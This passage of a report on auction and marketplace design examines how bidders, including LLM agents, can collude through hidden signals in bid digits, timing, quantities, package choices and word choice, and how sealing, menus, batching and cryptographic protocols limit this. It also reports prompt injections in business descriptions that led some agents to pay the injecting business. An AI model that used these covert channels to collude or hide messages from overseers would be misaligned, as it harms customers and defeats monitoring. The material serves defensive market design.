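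The bidder must guess which outcome its rival expects. If *p* is the probability that the rival asks for one item, asking for one is better when 80*p* + 32(1 − *p*) exceeds 64, so *p* must be more than two-thirds. For a bidder with value *v*, the threshold is *v*/(200 − *v*), which is 90 percent when *v* is $95. In an open auction, a bidder can cut back without guessing the rival's plan, because the rival sees the cut and then has its own reason to cut back too.

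Bidders may also hold back bids without hoping that others will cooperate. Suppose three identical items are for sale, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. Three bidders each want up to two items, and they value each item at $90, $80 and $60 respectively. If all bid honestly, the $80 bidder wins one item but earns nothing, because its own losing second bid sets the price at $80. If it drops that second bid, the price falls to $60 and it earns $20. Ausubel and Cramton call this demand reduction in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (1998). They prove that, apart from special cases, any auction where all winners pay the same price sometimes gives items to bidders who don't value them most. In the published version, Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues (2014) extend this result to auctions where winners pay their own bids, and find that neither rule is always better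 for efficiency or revenue.

The payment rule does affect collusion, however. When all winners pay the same price, a bidder can threaten rivals with a high bid without having to pay it. If two bidders each offer $100 for one of two items and nothing for the other, both pay zero. A bidder that wanted the second item too would have to outbid $100 and then pay $100 for each. Klemperer warns that bidders in sealed electricity auctions can punish rivals in this way. If winners pay their own bids, the same offers would leave each bidder paying $100. To get a low price they have to bid low, and either can then take both items by bidding slightly more. Fabra, in *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Auctions*, also finds that a single price makes collusion easier to sustain over time.

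An operator that wants to keep the single price can fix the problem in other ways. McAdams (2002), in *Modifying the Uniform-Price Auction to Eliminate 'Collusive-Seeming Equilibria'*, shows that these low-price outcomes disappear if the seller splits a small amount of cash among bidders who get less than they asked for at the final price. Letting the seller increase the quantity after seeing the bids also works. Switching to pay-your-bid rules is risky with software bidders because Banchio and Skrzypacz's learning algorithms drifted to very low bids under those rules when they were told only whether they had won.

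### Dividing items with ordinary bids

When the items differ, bidders in an open auction can use their opening bids to agree on who gets which. Brusco and Lopomo's *Collusion via Signalling in Simultaneous Ascending Bid Auctions with Heterogeneous Objects* (2002) shows that such an agreement can be stable even in a one-off sale. With two bidders and two items, each bidder first bids on the item it values more. If they choose different items, both stop bidding. If they choose the same one, they raise its price until one of them prefers to switch to the other item, and then both stop. If either bidder deviates, they go back to competing for both items.

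In one example at the start of this report, the first bidder valued the two items at 96 and 72, and its rival valued them at 6 and 54. If they split the items for 1 each, the first bidder earns 95. It would have earned 108 by competing, but it doesn't know its rival's values, only that the rival opened on the second item and so probably values that one more. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, competing against such a rival earns about 75 on average, so the first bidder accepts the split.

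The same is true for other values. Write a bidder's two values as fractions of 100, *a* for the item it prefers and *b* for the other. After the opening bids show that the rival prefers the other item, competing earns on average

*a*² − (*a*³ − *b*³)/3.

This is never more than *a*², while the split earns almost *a*. Since *a* is at most 1, *a*² is at most *a*, so the bidder does better by keeping to the split unless its value is close to the minimum bid.

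This strategy uses minimum bids and needs no codes or names, so neither a bid menu nor anonymity would stop it. Sealing the bids would, because no bidder could see where its rival started bidding. A clock auction, in which prices rise automatically, helps less. *On Some Collusive and Signaling Equilibria in Ascending Auctions for Multiple Objects* finds that many of the known signalling strategies no longer work in this format, but some that rely on retaliation still do.

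### Tests with people

In *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested whether people would find such strategies for themselves, using the set-up described earlier, in which fixed groups bid repeatedly for two items. They ran 120 separate markets with students at five universities. Each bidder's value for each item was a random whole number from 1 to 100. In some markets, anyone who won both items also earned a bonus of 50 or 101. The researchers called a market collusive if prices averaged less than half the level they would reach if everyone bid up to their value on each item.

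| Bidders | Bonus for winning both | Collusive markets, new bidders | Collusive markets, experienced bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 3 of 30 | 10 of 18 |
| 2 | 50 | 5 of 16 | 1 of 6 |
| 2 | 101 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 11 |
| 5 | None, 50 or 101 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 6 |

(Three of the markets in the last row had only three bidders because some people failed to turn up.)

Without a bonus, experienced pairs paid an average of 42 for the two items together, compared with the 67 predicted under competition. New groups of five paid 133, compared with a predicted 131. Theory explains part of this difference. Under Brusco and Lopomo's strategy, five bidders compete until only two remain, and by then prices are usually so high that the strategy changes the result in only about 5 percent of cases.

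The successful pairs used their opening bids as signals. In collusive markets without a bonus, 20 of 26 people opened by bidding on their preferred item at least three-quarters of the time, compared with 14 of 70 in competitive markets. When there was a bonus, splitting the items would have forfeited it, so colluding pairs mostly took turns winning both.

The evidence on punishment is weaker. Across the experiment, 79 people bid above their own values in at least two auctions, and only one of them was in a collusive market. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk suggest that many were punishing rivals, because in markets without a bonus 83 percent of these bids came after a rival had bid more than 5 on both items. But almost everyone in a competitive market bids more than 5 on both items, so the overbidding would usually follow such a bid even if it were a mistake.

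All of these auctions were open, so they can't show how much sealing would have helped. In *Demand Reduction and Preemptive Bidding in Multiunit License Auctions*, Goeree, Offerman and Sloof compared an ascending auction with a sealed one in which winners paid their own bids. Demand reduction was common in the ascending auction, even when it let in a newcomer that would harm the established bidders. No one appears to have run a similar comparison with LLM agents, although it would need little more than two agents and two items.

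### When the same bidders meet tomorrow

Sealing bids does much less to prevent hidden messages if the same bidders meet every day and the operator publishes the bids between auctions. Bidders can then read yesterday's bids as a message and answer with today's, as they could between rounds of an open auction.

Electricity markets work this way, and Cramton and Schwartz applied to them the remedies they had recommended for spectrum auctions. These were higher reserve prices, anonymity, licences for larger areas and bids on packages, the last two of which make a sale harder to divide. A daily market also needs a rule on when to release old bids, and Cramton advised Colombia's regulator on this in 2009.

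Colombian power stations submitted prices each day for the next day's electricity, and the market operator gave every participant the full data two days later. On 6 January the regulator invited Cramton to review this rule. On 24 January he recommended a 90-day delay, which took effect on 6 February.

*Relational Collusion in the Colombian Electricity Market* (Bernasconi, Espinosa and colleagues, 2024) found that some companies cut their bids by 30 to 40 percent after the invitation but before the rule changed. The researchers had picked out 14 generating units as likely cartel members, based on their location and fuel. Bids changed abruptly in that period at 11 of those 14 units, but at only 2 of the other 33.

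The timing is informative because the companies could still see each other's bids. A cartel member gives up profit today in return for high prices later, so it has no reason to keep doing this once it expects the cartel to collapse. Before the announcement, cartel units often bid about four times the price that would have earned them the most that day. The researchers estimate that undercutting the others was profitable under the 90-day rule but not under the two-day rule.

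They don't claim that the longer delay itself ended the cartel, and its members may not have relied on published bids alone. Bids for some cartel units rose a day before others were declared unavailable, as if the bidders knew in advance. Employees who set bids had also attended engineering meetings they weren't allowed to attend, and they stopped going after the reform. Sealing bids can't prevent such conversations, but it can make it harder for members to check who kept the agreement.

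Secrecy can also weaken competition. Bernasconi and colleagues mention a case in which this happened after a petrol retailer lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. Regulators have chosen very different delays before publishing bids. In a post on the blog *Knowledge Problem*, Giberson quotes a US order that electricity bids should stay private for six months and then be published without names, and notes that Australia's market was posting each day's bids the next morning.

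### Batches for fast traders

Stock exchanges usually trade continuously, so a computer can see a rival's order and respond within a fraction of a second. Budish, Cramton and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders, then executes all matching orders at one price.

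Suppose three traders each want to buy one share, at up to $104, $102 and $99, and three each want to sell one, for at least $97, $100 and $103. The two highest buyers can trade with the two lowest sellers at any price from $100 to $102, and the exchange might choose $101. An order that arrives at the start of the interval has no advantage over an identical one that arrives at the end.

The proposal was meant to stop traders from spending money on tiny gains in speed, but it also suits agent marketplaces. Agents can't react to each other within a batch, and the operator has no reason to publish when each order arrived. In a half-hour session with one batch a minute, an agent can still send 4.9 bits through its choice among the 30 batches. If the operator published arrival times to the second, the choice of time would carry 10.8 bits.

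Very short batches give little protection against collusion, because half an hour of one-second batches is 1,800 auctions in a row. If the operator publishes each result immediately, an agent can answer a message one second later. Longer batches slow the exchange of messages and bring more bidders into each auction, but they also make honest traders wait. And because everyone in a batch trades at the same price, two large buyers in a thin market could still use high bids as threats that cost them nothing.

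### Protocols with only one valid message

Sealed bidding normally requires bidders to trust an operator, who sees every bid. Secure multiparty computation removes the need for that trust by letting bidders exchange encrypted messages and calculate the winner and price together, without revealing anything else. But these encrypted messages can also carry hidden ones. Encryption uses random numbers, so the same bid can be encrypted in an enormous number of ways. A bidder could send the number 378 by encrypting the same bid repeatedly until the result ended in those digits, which would take about a thousand attempts.

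In *Collusion-Free Protocols*, Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) prevent hidden messages instead of trying to detect them. Detection is unreliable because of two established results. Every secure protocol needs randomness, and nobody can reliably detect a hidden message in data that contains even a small amount of it.

The definition of a collusion-free protocol starts from an ideal in which each participant sits in a cage that blocks all signals and can communicate only with a trusted referee. On its turn, a participant either chooses an action or quits, and the referee tells it only what the rules allow. A protocol is collusion-free if dishonest participants can achieve no more by using it than they could from the cages. They may still plan together beforehand and share information afterwards.

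The protocol has two stages:

1. Before the game starts, the participants generate all the random numbers they will need and lock them in with commitments. A commitment works like a sealed box, whose contents stay hidden but can't be changed. Participants can hide messages at this stage, but they have not yet learned anything about the game, so they have nothing to report that they could not have discussed earlier.
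2. During the game, the locked-in numbers determine the exact message for every possible action. The sender attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the message is correct without revealing the secret numbers behind it. If either the message or the proof is wrong, the honest participants stop.

Each message must have only one valid form, because any choice can carry information. If a bid had two valid encrypted forms, a bidder could send one bit by choosing between them, and a thousand such messages could carry a thousand bits. The same applies to the proof, so Lepinski and colleagues use a kind that has only one valid form.

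The participants also need physical envelopes. If a bidder generated its own secret keys, it could give them before the game to an accomplice, who could then extract secrets from the bidder's later proofs. So each bidder's secrets depend partly on numbers that the others supply in envelopes. Everyone must put all their envelopes on the table before anyone opens one, so nobody can pass on what they have just read. One honest participant is enough to make the numbers unpredictable. Lepinski and colleagues prove that public messages alone can't achieve this for every game.

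Even a perfect protocol leaves participants free to choose their actions. The paper shows the limits of collusion with a card game. A referee secretly deals Alice three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Alice publicly guesses the colour of the first card, then Bob guesses the second and Carol the third. If Alice had a hidden channel to Bob, she could tell him the colour of the second card, and both would always be right. Without one, she can still help Bob by announcing the second card's colour as her guess for the first. Bob is then always right, but Alice is right only half the time.

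No protocol can forbid that guess, because it is a legal move. Similarly, a bidder may pay a little more or give up an item to send a message through its bid. The protocol removes the free choices around the bid, while bid menus and limits on publication address messages in the bid itself. The protocol also doesn't prevent signals outside the messages, such as their timing.

A more serious limitation for auctions is that the result covers only games with a limited number of actions, all of which everyone sees immediately. Lepinski and colleagues prove that some games with private actions have no collusion-free protocol, including a version of poker in which players hide which cards they replace. A sealed auction whose losing bids stay secret also has private actions, so their theorem does not guarantee a collusion-free version.

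### Adding a mediator

With a mediator, the bids can stay private. In *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*, Alwen, Katz and colleagues have every participant communicate only through the mediator. They start with an ordinary secure protocol and change how each message is sent. The sender and mediator jointly compute the message, so that the mediator receives it but the sender can't shape it freely. The mediator then makes a fresh commitment to the message for each of the other participants, using its own random numbers. The recipients can continue the calculation without seeing anything that the sender chose.

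If the mediator is honest, participants can't use the protocol's messages to communicate secretly, even if all of them are dishonest. A dishonest mediator can pass messages between colluding bidders, but it can't read honest bidders' secret inputs or falsify their results. This protection requires a reliable way for bidders to identify each other. Otherwise, the mediator could divide them into groups and run a separate auction in each.

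Bidders could also send a message by quitting. In an earlier version by Alwen, shelat and Visconti, a bidder could send about log₂ *r* bits by choosing when to leave a protocol with *r* rounds. With 1,024 rounds that is 10 bits, enough to name one of the FCC's 493 markets. The newer version hides who quit and when, so the others learn only whether anybody quit, which is one bit.

An Israeli health fund did something similar without cryptography when it invited insurance companies to bid. It seated the bidders in separate rooms, searched them for phones and sent an auctioneer from room to room to report results and collect bids. An agent marketplace can do this more easily, since all bids already go through its operator. If the operator is honest and agents send it only the number of a menu option, they have no protocol messages in which to hide anything. Cryptography is worth its extra complexity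 mainly when bidders don't trust the operator.

### What sealed bidding costs

Sealing stops bidders from learning from one another as the price rises. By the linkage principle, this can lower the seller's revenue unless the bidders already know their own values. The case for sealing is therefore strongest when two or three well-informed bidders want items that they can easily divide among themselves. When there are many uncertain bidders, sealing keeps more useful information from them and prevents less collusion.

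Sealed bids also make it harder to bid for combinations. Suppose an agent needs two computing jobs to earn $100 and earns nothing from one alone. If it bids $45 for each in separate sealed auctions and wins only one, it loses $45. In an open auction it could watch both prices before committing more money, but it might still win only one. Among Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's new pairs of bidders in open auctions, average efficiency was 95 percent without a bonus and 90 percent with the large one.

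An operator can instead accept a sealed bid of $90 that covers both jobs or neither. But ten items can form 1,023 packages, and working out the value of each takes effort even for software. If the operator publishes which package an agent chose, that choice alone can carry about 10 bits, so the operator should not publish losing package bids.

Bidders must also trust the operator to apply the rules. In *Credible Auctions* (2020), Akbarpour and Li study operators that cheat whenever no bidder can detect it. Suppose the two highest bids in a sealed auction are $100 and $60, and the winner should pay the second-highest bid. The operator can claim that the other bid was $99 and keep an extra $39. If the winner pays its own bid, the operator can't inflate the price this way, but bidders have to guess how far below their values to bid. An open ascending auction avoids both problems in Akbarpour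 and Li's model, provided that the seller sets the right reserve price. The operator could invent a rival bidder to raise the price, but it would risk losing the real buyer and would not gain on average.

Publishing every bid afterwards would let outsiders check the result, but in a repeated market it would also let agents read messages hidden in one another's bids before the next auction. The operator could instead publish a commitment to each bid and a zero-knowledge proof that the winner and price follow from the committed bids. The operator should create the commitments itself and privately show each bidder how to check its own, because bidders who created their own commitments could hide messages in the random numbers used to make them. Someone independent would still have to confirm that every bid came from a real account, because the proof would be valid even if the operator had invented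 a bidder.

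## Closing the channels outside the price

A bidder that can't put a message in its price can try another field. The FCC was already using bid menus when it sold three identical nationwide licences, named K, L and M, in Auction 18. Salmon (2003), in *Preventing Collusion between Firms in Auctions*, describes how a bidder that needed exactly one licence bid on M in one round, on all three in the next, and then on M alone again, even when it already held the high bid there. The bidder was offering to leave K and L to the others if they would leave M to it.

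The other bidders ignored the offer for 15 rounds, until all but one of them had dropped out. The signaller's own bids had pushed up the price of M, so it paid $3.9 million, while K and L sold for $3.2 million and $3.0 million. The FCC could have prevented the signal by selling the three licences as interchangeable and asking each bidder only how many it wanted. Honest bidders would have lost nothing, since the licences were identical.

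### Cancelled bids

Bidders sometimes have an honest reason to withdraw a bid. A company that needs five neighbouring licences may already hold the high bids on four when the fifth becomes too expensive. Auction designers call the risk of paying for an incomplete set the exposure problem, and the FCC allowed withdrawals to reduce that risk.

Withdrawals also made threats clearer. In Salmon's example, a rival holds licence 105 at $4,500,000, and a bidder wants that rival not to bid on licence 242. The bidder offers $5,000,242 for licence 105 and then withdraws. The withdrawal draws attention to the final digits, in case the rival overlooked them. It also resets the minimum bid to $4,500,000, so a rival that gives in can recover licence 105 at the old price, whereas McLeod had to pay more to recover Waterloo.

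If a bidder withdrew a bid and the licence later sold for less, the FCC charged the bidder the shortfall. A bidder could still use a withdrawn bid as a threat without paying. Omnipoint, for example, had no shortfall to pay on its withdrawn Lancaster bid because NextWave then bid more.

The FCC's *Competitive Bidding Proceeding* (1998) records the argument over limiting bid withdrawals. AT&T said withdrawals were critical to its strategy and the FCC should deal with abuses case by case, although it admitted that a bidder's true intent is hard to determine. NextWave, which had been Omnipoint's target, supported a limit. The FCC told its staff to consider restricting the number of rounds in which bidders could withdraw.

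The limit that followed let each bidder withdraw bids in only two rounds, which it could choose. This barely restricts an honest bidder, which can drop a whole group of licences in one round, but a bidder that uses withdrawals to make repeated threats soon runs out of chances. Salmon, who had worked as an economist at the FCC, reports that the limit virtually eliminated withdrawals as signals. Bid menus probably helped, since they removed the digits that a withdrawal could draw attention to.

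An agent marketplace can be stricter. It can let agents cancel freely until a round closes, publish only the bids that remain, and make those bids binding. Agents that need a combination of items can then submit a package bid.

### Dates, footnotes and codes

US airlines provide the best-documented example of competitors using the fields around a price. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) sets out the government's case that eight airlines fixed fares through a computer system they jointly owned. Each airline submitted fare changes at least once every working day, and the system passed them to the other airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems.

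A fare came with several other fields, and the settlement restricted each of them:

| Field | Honest purpose | Alleged use | Rule in the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | When a fare goes on sale | Proposing an increase | Banned |
| Last ticket date | When a fare ends | Offering to end a discount | Allowed only for advertised sales or to match another airline's fare |
| Footnote label, such as A or 32 | Pointing to dates and travel limits | Linking fares on different routes | No labels for empty footnotes, and no two labels for identical ones |
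| Fare code | Class and conditions | Marking a discount as a punishment | Only class and conditions |

To propose an increase, an airline entered a higher fare with a first ticket date in the future. Customers couldn't buy the fare yet, so the airline lost no sales by proposing it. Other airlines could agree by entering the same fare and date, or make a counteroffer by entering different ones. If the airlines needed more time, they postponed the date. A Continental employee wrote that new fares could be "delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

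In April 1989, American offered discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta offered the same discounts on all its flights. American responded with three sets of fares:

1. It matched Delta's discounts on all its own Dallas–Chicago flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away.
2. It entered discounts limited to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future.
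3. It entered the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs, with the same footnote label and last ticket date as in the first set.

American used the shared label and date to tell Delta that it would end the Atlanta discounts if Delta restricted its Chicago ones. A Delta employee called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares before their last ticket date. Many travellers between Dallas and Chicago then paid up to $138 more for a round trip.

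The labels helped the target understand the threat. According to the Department of Justice, they also let airlines punish one another with less risk of setting off further fare cuts. Without a label marking the cut as a punishment, a third airline that saw American cut fares to Atlanta might have thought American was starting a price war and cut its own fares.

The government identified more than fifty such agreements. Its economist estimated that one of them cost passengers at least $11 million in just 29 of the 400 markets it affected. The airlines settled without a trial and without admitting anything.

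The ticket dates were wrong 54 percent of the time, which weakens any defense of them as useful notice to customers. The footnote labels were even less useful to customers because travel agents' screens didn't show them. The airlines' own computers could sort the fares by label and date across every route.

A market operator can apply the settlement's rules automatically. Customers should be able to immediately accept any offer that competitors can see, so a seller can't test a price without risking a sale at that price. The operator should assign all reference codes itself and allow only one way to write each condition. The settlement also banned fares that existed solely to communicate, such as a higher fare listed beside a cheaper but otherwise identical one. Software can reject these without judging intent, because no sensible customer would choose the higher fare.

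These rules have a drawback, since a seller may have a good reason to announce a future price. The settlement let airlines advertise to the public when a sale would end and make general statements about rising fares. It also left them free to cut fares on a rival's important routes, so they could still retaliate without attaching a label to the fare.

### Quantities

There is little evidence that traders have deliberately used quantities as a code. Block sizes identified some of Alberta's power companies, but the companies may not have intended this. Still, an agent that can order any whole number of units up to 20,000 can convey up to 14.3 bits through its choice of quantity.

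If the operator sells only in lots of 1,000, the capacity falls to 4.4 bits. To estimate the cost, suppose that each unit an agent buys is worth *s* dollars less to it than the one before. Buying *e* units too many or too few loses *se*²/2. If the agent rounds its order to the nearest lot of *L* units, the error is spread evenly between −*L*/2 and *L*/2, so the average loss is

*sL*²/24.

For example, suppose the price is $1 and the value of each additional unit to the agent falls steadily from $2 for the first unit to $1 at 10,000 units. The agent gains $5,000 from buying 10,000 units, and having to buy in lots of 1,000 would cost it about $4 on average. Rounding would cost more for a buyer that needs exactly 10,378 seats. For such goods, the operator can accept exact orders and publish rounded quantities.

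Large lots don't help much if agents can split their orders. An agent that wants ten lots can order them in 512 ways, such as all at once or three and then seven. If the operator publishes each order separately, the agent can use its choice of split to signal any of the FCC's 493 markets while buying exactly what it wants. The operator should therefore publish only each agent's total for the round.

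### Timing

In the FCC's early auctions, the earliest of several equal bids became the standing high bid, so honest bidders had a reason to hurry. Breaking ties at random removes that reason, and the operator no longer needs to publish arrival times.

LLM agents can make speed matter even without such a rule. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents bought from businesses' agents. Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and almost never chose the third. The researchers estimated that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. These rates suggest that a business would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its offer. They do not measure how much customers lost, since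 a customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers.

An operator can hide the exact timing of offers by running the market in rounds, collecting offers in batches, or adding a random delay to each one. For a half-hour session, this table adds random delays and waiting times to the earlier figures for batches:

| When the operator publishes an offer | Capacity of the choice of time | Average wait |
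|---|---|---|
| Immediately, to the second | 10.8 bits | None |
| After a random delay of up to a minute | About 4.9 bits | 30 seconds |
| In one-minute batches | 4.9 bits | 30 seconds |
| At the end of the half-hour round | 0 bits | 15 minutes |

The random delay leaves 4.9 bits because an agent can choose to send its offers only at whole minutes. A delay of less than a minute can't make one of these times look like the next, so a rival can still tell all 30 apart. Batches are a better choice than random delays because they hide as much for the same average wait and also end the race to be first. The operator can deliver each batch in random order. Most of the stronger models in Bansal and colleagues' market showed little preference for any position in a list of search results, but the researchers did not test whether agents fairly compare proposals that arrive together.

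The airline settlement also barred the company that ran the fare system from sending fare changes to other airlines before it sent them to the reservation systems, or more often than at least one of those systems updated its fares. Without this rule, airlines could have shown each other a fare and withdrawn it before any customer could buy it. An agent marketplace that shows offers to both customers and competitors needs the same rule.

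### What agents write to each other

Free text has far more capacity than any of these fields. A message of 200 keyboard characters can carry about 1,314 bits. Text that must look ordinary carries less, but nine places where either of two synonyms would fit are enough to identify one of the FCC's markets. LLM agents also use text to collude openly, as some sellers in Agrawal and colleagues' metal market did.

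Text also has legitimate uses, and two marketplace experiments give some idea of how useful it is. In Bansal and colleagues' market, agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among up to 300 businesses. The customers' agents started the conversations, and they could search, write to businesses and pay. The businesses' agents could write back and send order proposals, which were structured forms listing items, quantities and prices.

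Each customer wanted particular items and amenities, such as a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the items, and any other purchase was worth nothing. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who paid $10 at a suitable restaurant gained $12, while one who paid $9 at a restaurant without live music lost $9.

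Agents running on several leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did better than two simpler methods, which were picking a business at random from those with the right items and picking the cheapest of them without checking amenities. When the search returned the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

Conversation measurably improved results in this experiment, but that doesn't show that agents need free text. The conversations helped because the market had not published every business's items, prices and amenities. The best possible result comes from picking the cheapest business that has all the required items and amenities, and a simple program could find it without asking anyone if a form listed this information.

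More choice also made the agents' purchases worse. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded real goods using ordinary language rather than forms. In December 2025, Anthropic interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and gave each employee's agent $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, offers and counteroffers in a shared Slack channel without consulting the employees. The software chose at random which agent would act next, so agents could not gain an advantage by responding faster.

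The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One agent offered a free day with its owner's dog, and another agent accepted on behalf of a colleague after a long discussion. A form with fields for an item, its condition and its price might have had no place for that offer. Another agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 as a gift to itself, apparently because it liked the seller's description of them as "perfectly spherical orbs of possibility".

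These trades suggest what a form could miss, but Anthropic did not run the same market with forms, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals depended on free text. Agents also made mistakes that more conversation with their owners might have prevented, such as buying one owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Bargaining in text also favoured people with better agents. In two of the market's four runs, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Replacing text with a form might not remove this gap, because some of it came from the opening price. Opus first asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and sold it for $65, while Haiku asked $40 and sold it for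 $35.

### How much text to allow

The simplest restriction is to block text between competitors. Rival sellers rarely need to talk to serve a customer, so the block usually does little harm. Blocking text is harder when competitors also do business with each other. During the FCC's auctions, telephone companies still had to negotiate over matters such as roaming, which lets one company's customers use another's network. The FCC warned that such talks could reveal bidding strategy, but it declined to list safe topics and left companies to judge for themselves.

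If the marketplace allows text only between a buyer and a seller, they can still ask and answer useful questions. The operator should deliver these messages privately, because a public conversation can also carry messages to competitors. A seller might still open a buyer account to talk to a rival, so the operator must check who owns each account. Even then, a buyer can pass messages between two sellers, or make a private deal with one of them, as in the LessWrong experiment.

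Structured fields leave the least room for hidden messages, if they record facts someone can check. Ten yes-or-no questions about a restaurant have 1,024 possible sets of answers, but a restaurant that answers honestly can give only one. The operator should require an answer to every question, because a seller that may skip some can send a message through which ones it skips. The operator should also fix the order of the fields and the words allowed in each.

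Forms also protect agents from manipulation, because a yes-or-no field has no room for a prompt injection, a passage written to look like instructions to the agent reading it. Bansal and colleagues let businesses put misleading text, including prompt injections, in their public descriptions. The injections often led agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the business that wrote them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

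For most marketplaces, a sensible compromise is to use forms for everything competitors can see and private text for questions between a buyer and a seller. Only the form should be binding, as with the order proposals in Bansal and colleagues' market. Agents can then discuss a trade freely but have to state its terms in fixed fields. If buyers keep asking the same question, the operator can add a field for it. The Microsoft software already lets agents look up new types of action as the operator adds them, so existing agents keep working when the market changes.

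Unusual offers, such as the day with the dog, need a separate category with a free-text description. The operator can show these descriptions only to potential buyers and keep them out of the public record. It could also have a language model rewrite them in standard wording, which would remove messages hidden in the choice of synonyms but not those hidden in the facts. Rewriting might also remove the detail that would attract a buyer, so the operator should compare the number of trades with and without rewriting.

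## Putting a design together and testing it

Suppose eight agents bid every day for ten one-hour lots of computing time. The market has time for 20 rounds a day, and no lot is worth more than $100 to any agent. The operator is choosing between an open auction where agents can bid any amount, an open auction with a bid menu, a clock auction and a sealed auction. It can compare them on paper, test the most promising ones with trial agents, and then watch the live bids for signs of trouble.

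### One market, four designs

In either open auction, an agent can bid on every lot in every round, or 200 times a day. If bids can be any whole-cent amount up to $100, each has 10,000 possible values, so a day's bids can carry up to 2,658 bits. A menu of nine amounts lowers this to 634 bits, or 664 if agents can also stay out. No agent would reach these limits in practice, partly because its bids on a lot normally have to rise, which alone lowers the limit for whole-cent bids to about 2,050 bits.

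The clock price starts at zero and rises by $5 a round. An agent that drops out of the bidding on a lot can't return, so it has 21 options on each lot, including staying to the end, and can send its rivals up to 44 bits across all the lots. In the sealed auction, agents bid once on each lot and can't see each other's bids until the results appear.

To estimate each design's cost, suppose agents bid honestly and their values for each lot are independent and spread evenly between $0 and $100. The highest of eight values then averages $88.89. With *n* bidders and price steps of width *d* (as a fraction of the $100 range), the expected loss from coarse prices is about *nd*²/12 of that range. The clock's $5 steps therefore lose about 17 cents a lot. If the open auctions require raises of 10 percent, they lose about 52 cents a lot because their steps are wider than $5 near the final price.

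| Design | Most one agent can show its rivals in a day | Average value lost per lot | Decisions by all agents per day | What rivals learn in time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, whole cents | 2,658 bits | 52 cents | Up to 160 | Every bid |
| Open, nine-amount menu | 634 bits | 52 cents | Up to 160 | Every bid, in coarse steps |
| Clock | 44 bits | 17 cents | Up to 160 | Prices and the number of agents left |
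| Sealed | None until the results | Almost nothing | 8 | Nothing |

Here the clock does better than the menu on both capacity and efficiency. The open auctions may also run out of time. If the price of a lot rises 10 percent a round, it has to start at about $17 to reach $100 by round 20, unless someone makes a jump bid.

Agents may also wait until the last round to bid. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* includes a simulated marketplace modelled on eBay. The winner made its decisive bid in the last period in 19 of 30 auctions that closed at a fixed time, but in only 2 of 30 where late bids extended the auction. If the open market stops after round 20, agents may learn little from the earlier rounds.

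The clock still allows 44 bits, and colluding agents need only 3.3 to name one of ten lots. An agent that wants three lots can signal by choosing when to leave the other seven, at almost no cost. The operator can hide most of these choices by announcing only whether more than one agent remains on each lot. If the ten hours are interchangeable, it can also ask agents only how many they want at each price, which lowers the limit to about 25 bits.

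The sealed auction's advantage depends on what the operator publishes afterwards. If it posts every bid in cents each evening, an agent can send its rivals 133 bits before the next day's auction, three times as much as in the clock auction.

### Matching the design to the lots

When agents know what each lot is worth to them, an open clock auction is a good default, partly because some LLM agents bid more accurately in it. In the September 2026 version of the study just mentioned, GPT-4o's bids missed the honest benchmark by 10.7 percent in a sealed second-price auction and by 0.8 percent in the clock auction.

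GPT-5-mini, however, never completed a clock auction. Its responses gave the best strategy but did not go through the price steps one by one, so the researchers recorded no bids. An operator should therefore also accept proxy bids, as the FCC does.

Describing a sealed auction as a clock auction may bring some of the benefit without extra rounds. When GPT-4o was prompted to treat its bid as the price at which it would leave an imaginary clock auction, its average underbidding fell by 47 percent. But the same wording raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's average error from 5.0 to 9.3 percent.

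A sealed auction is safer when few agents seriously want each lot, which can easily happen here. If each of the eight agents wants three of the ten lots, a lot has only 2.4 bidders on average.

Agents may also be unsure what an hour is worth, perhaps because they don't know how fast the hardware is. The operator should then publish its own speed measurements before the auction. Bidders don't control those figures, so they can't use them to send messages. If agents still need to learn from each other, a clock auction can show the number of remaining bidders as a range.

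If some lots are worth more together, the operator should accept sealed package bids. When jobs need several hours in a row, the operator can limit agents to the 55 packages that are single lots or unbroken runs of hours. This makes bidding simpler and reduces the information that a published choice of package can carry from 10 bits to 5.8.

### Replacing the digits

Capacity tells the operator how much agents could communicate, but not whether they do. To find out, it can run the same agents with the same values in three versions of the open auction with free amounts:

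- **Visible:** rivals see every bid in full.
- **Hidden:** agents see only the next minimum bid and whether they are winning.
- **Scrambled:** rivals see every bid, but the operator replaces the cents with random ones.

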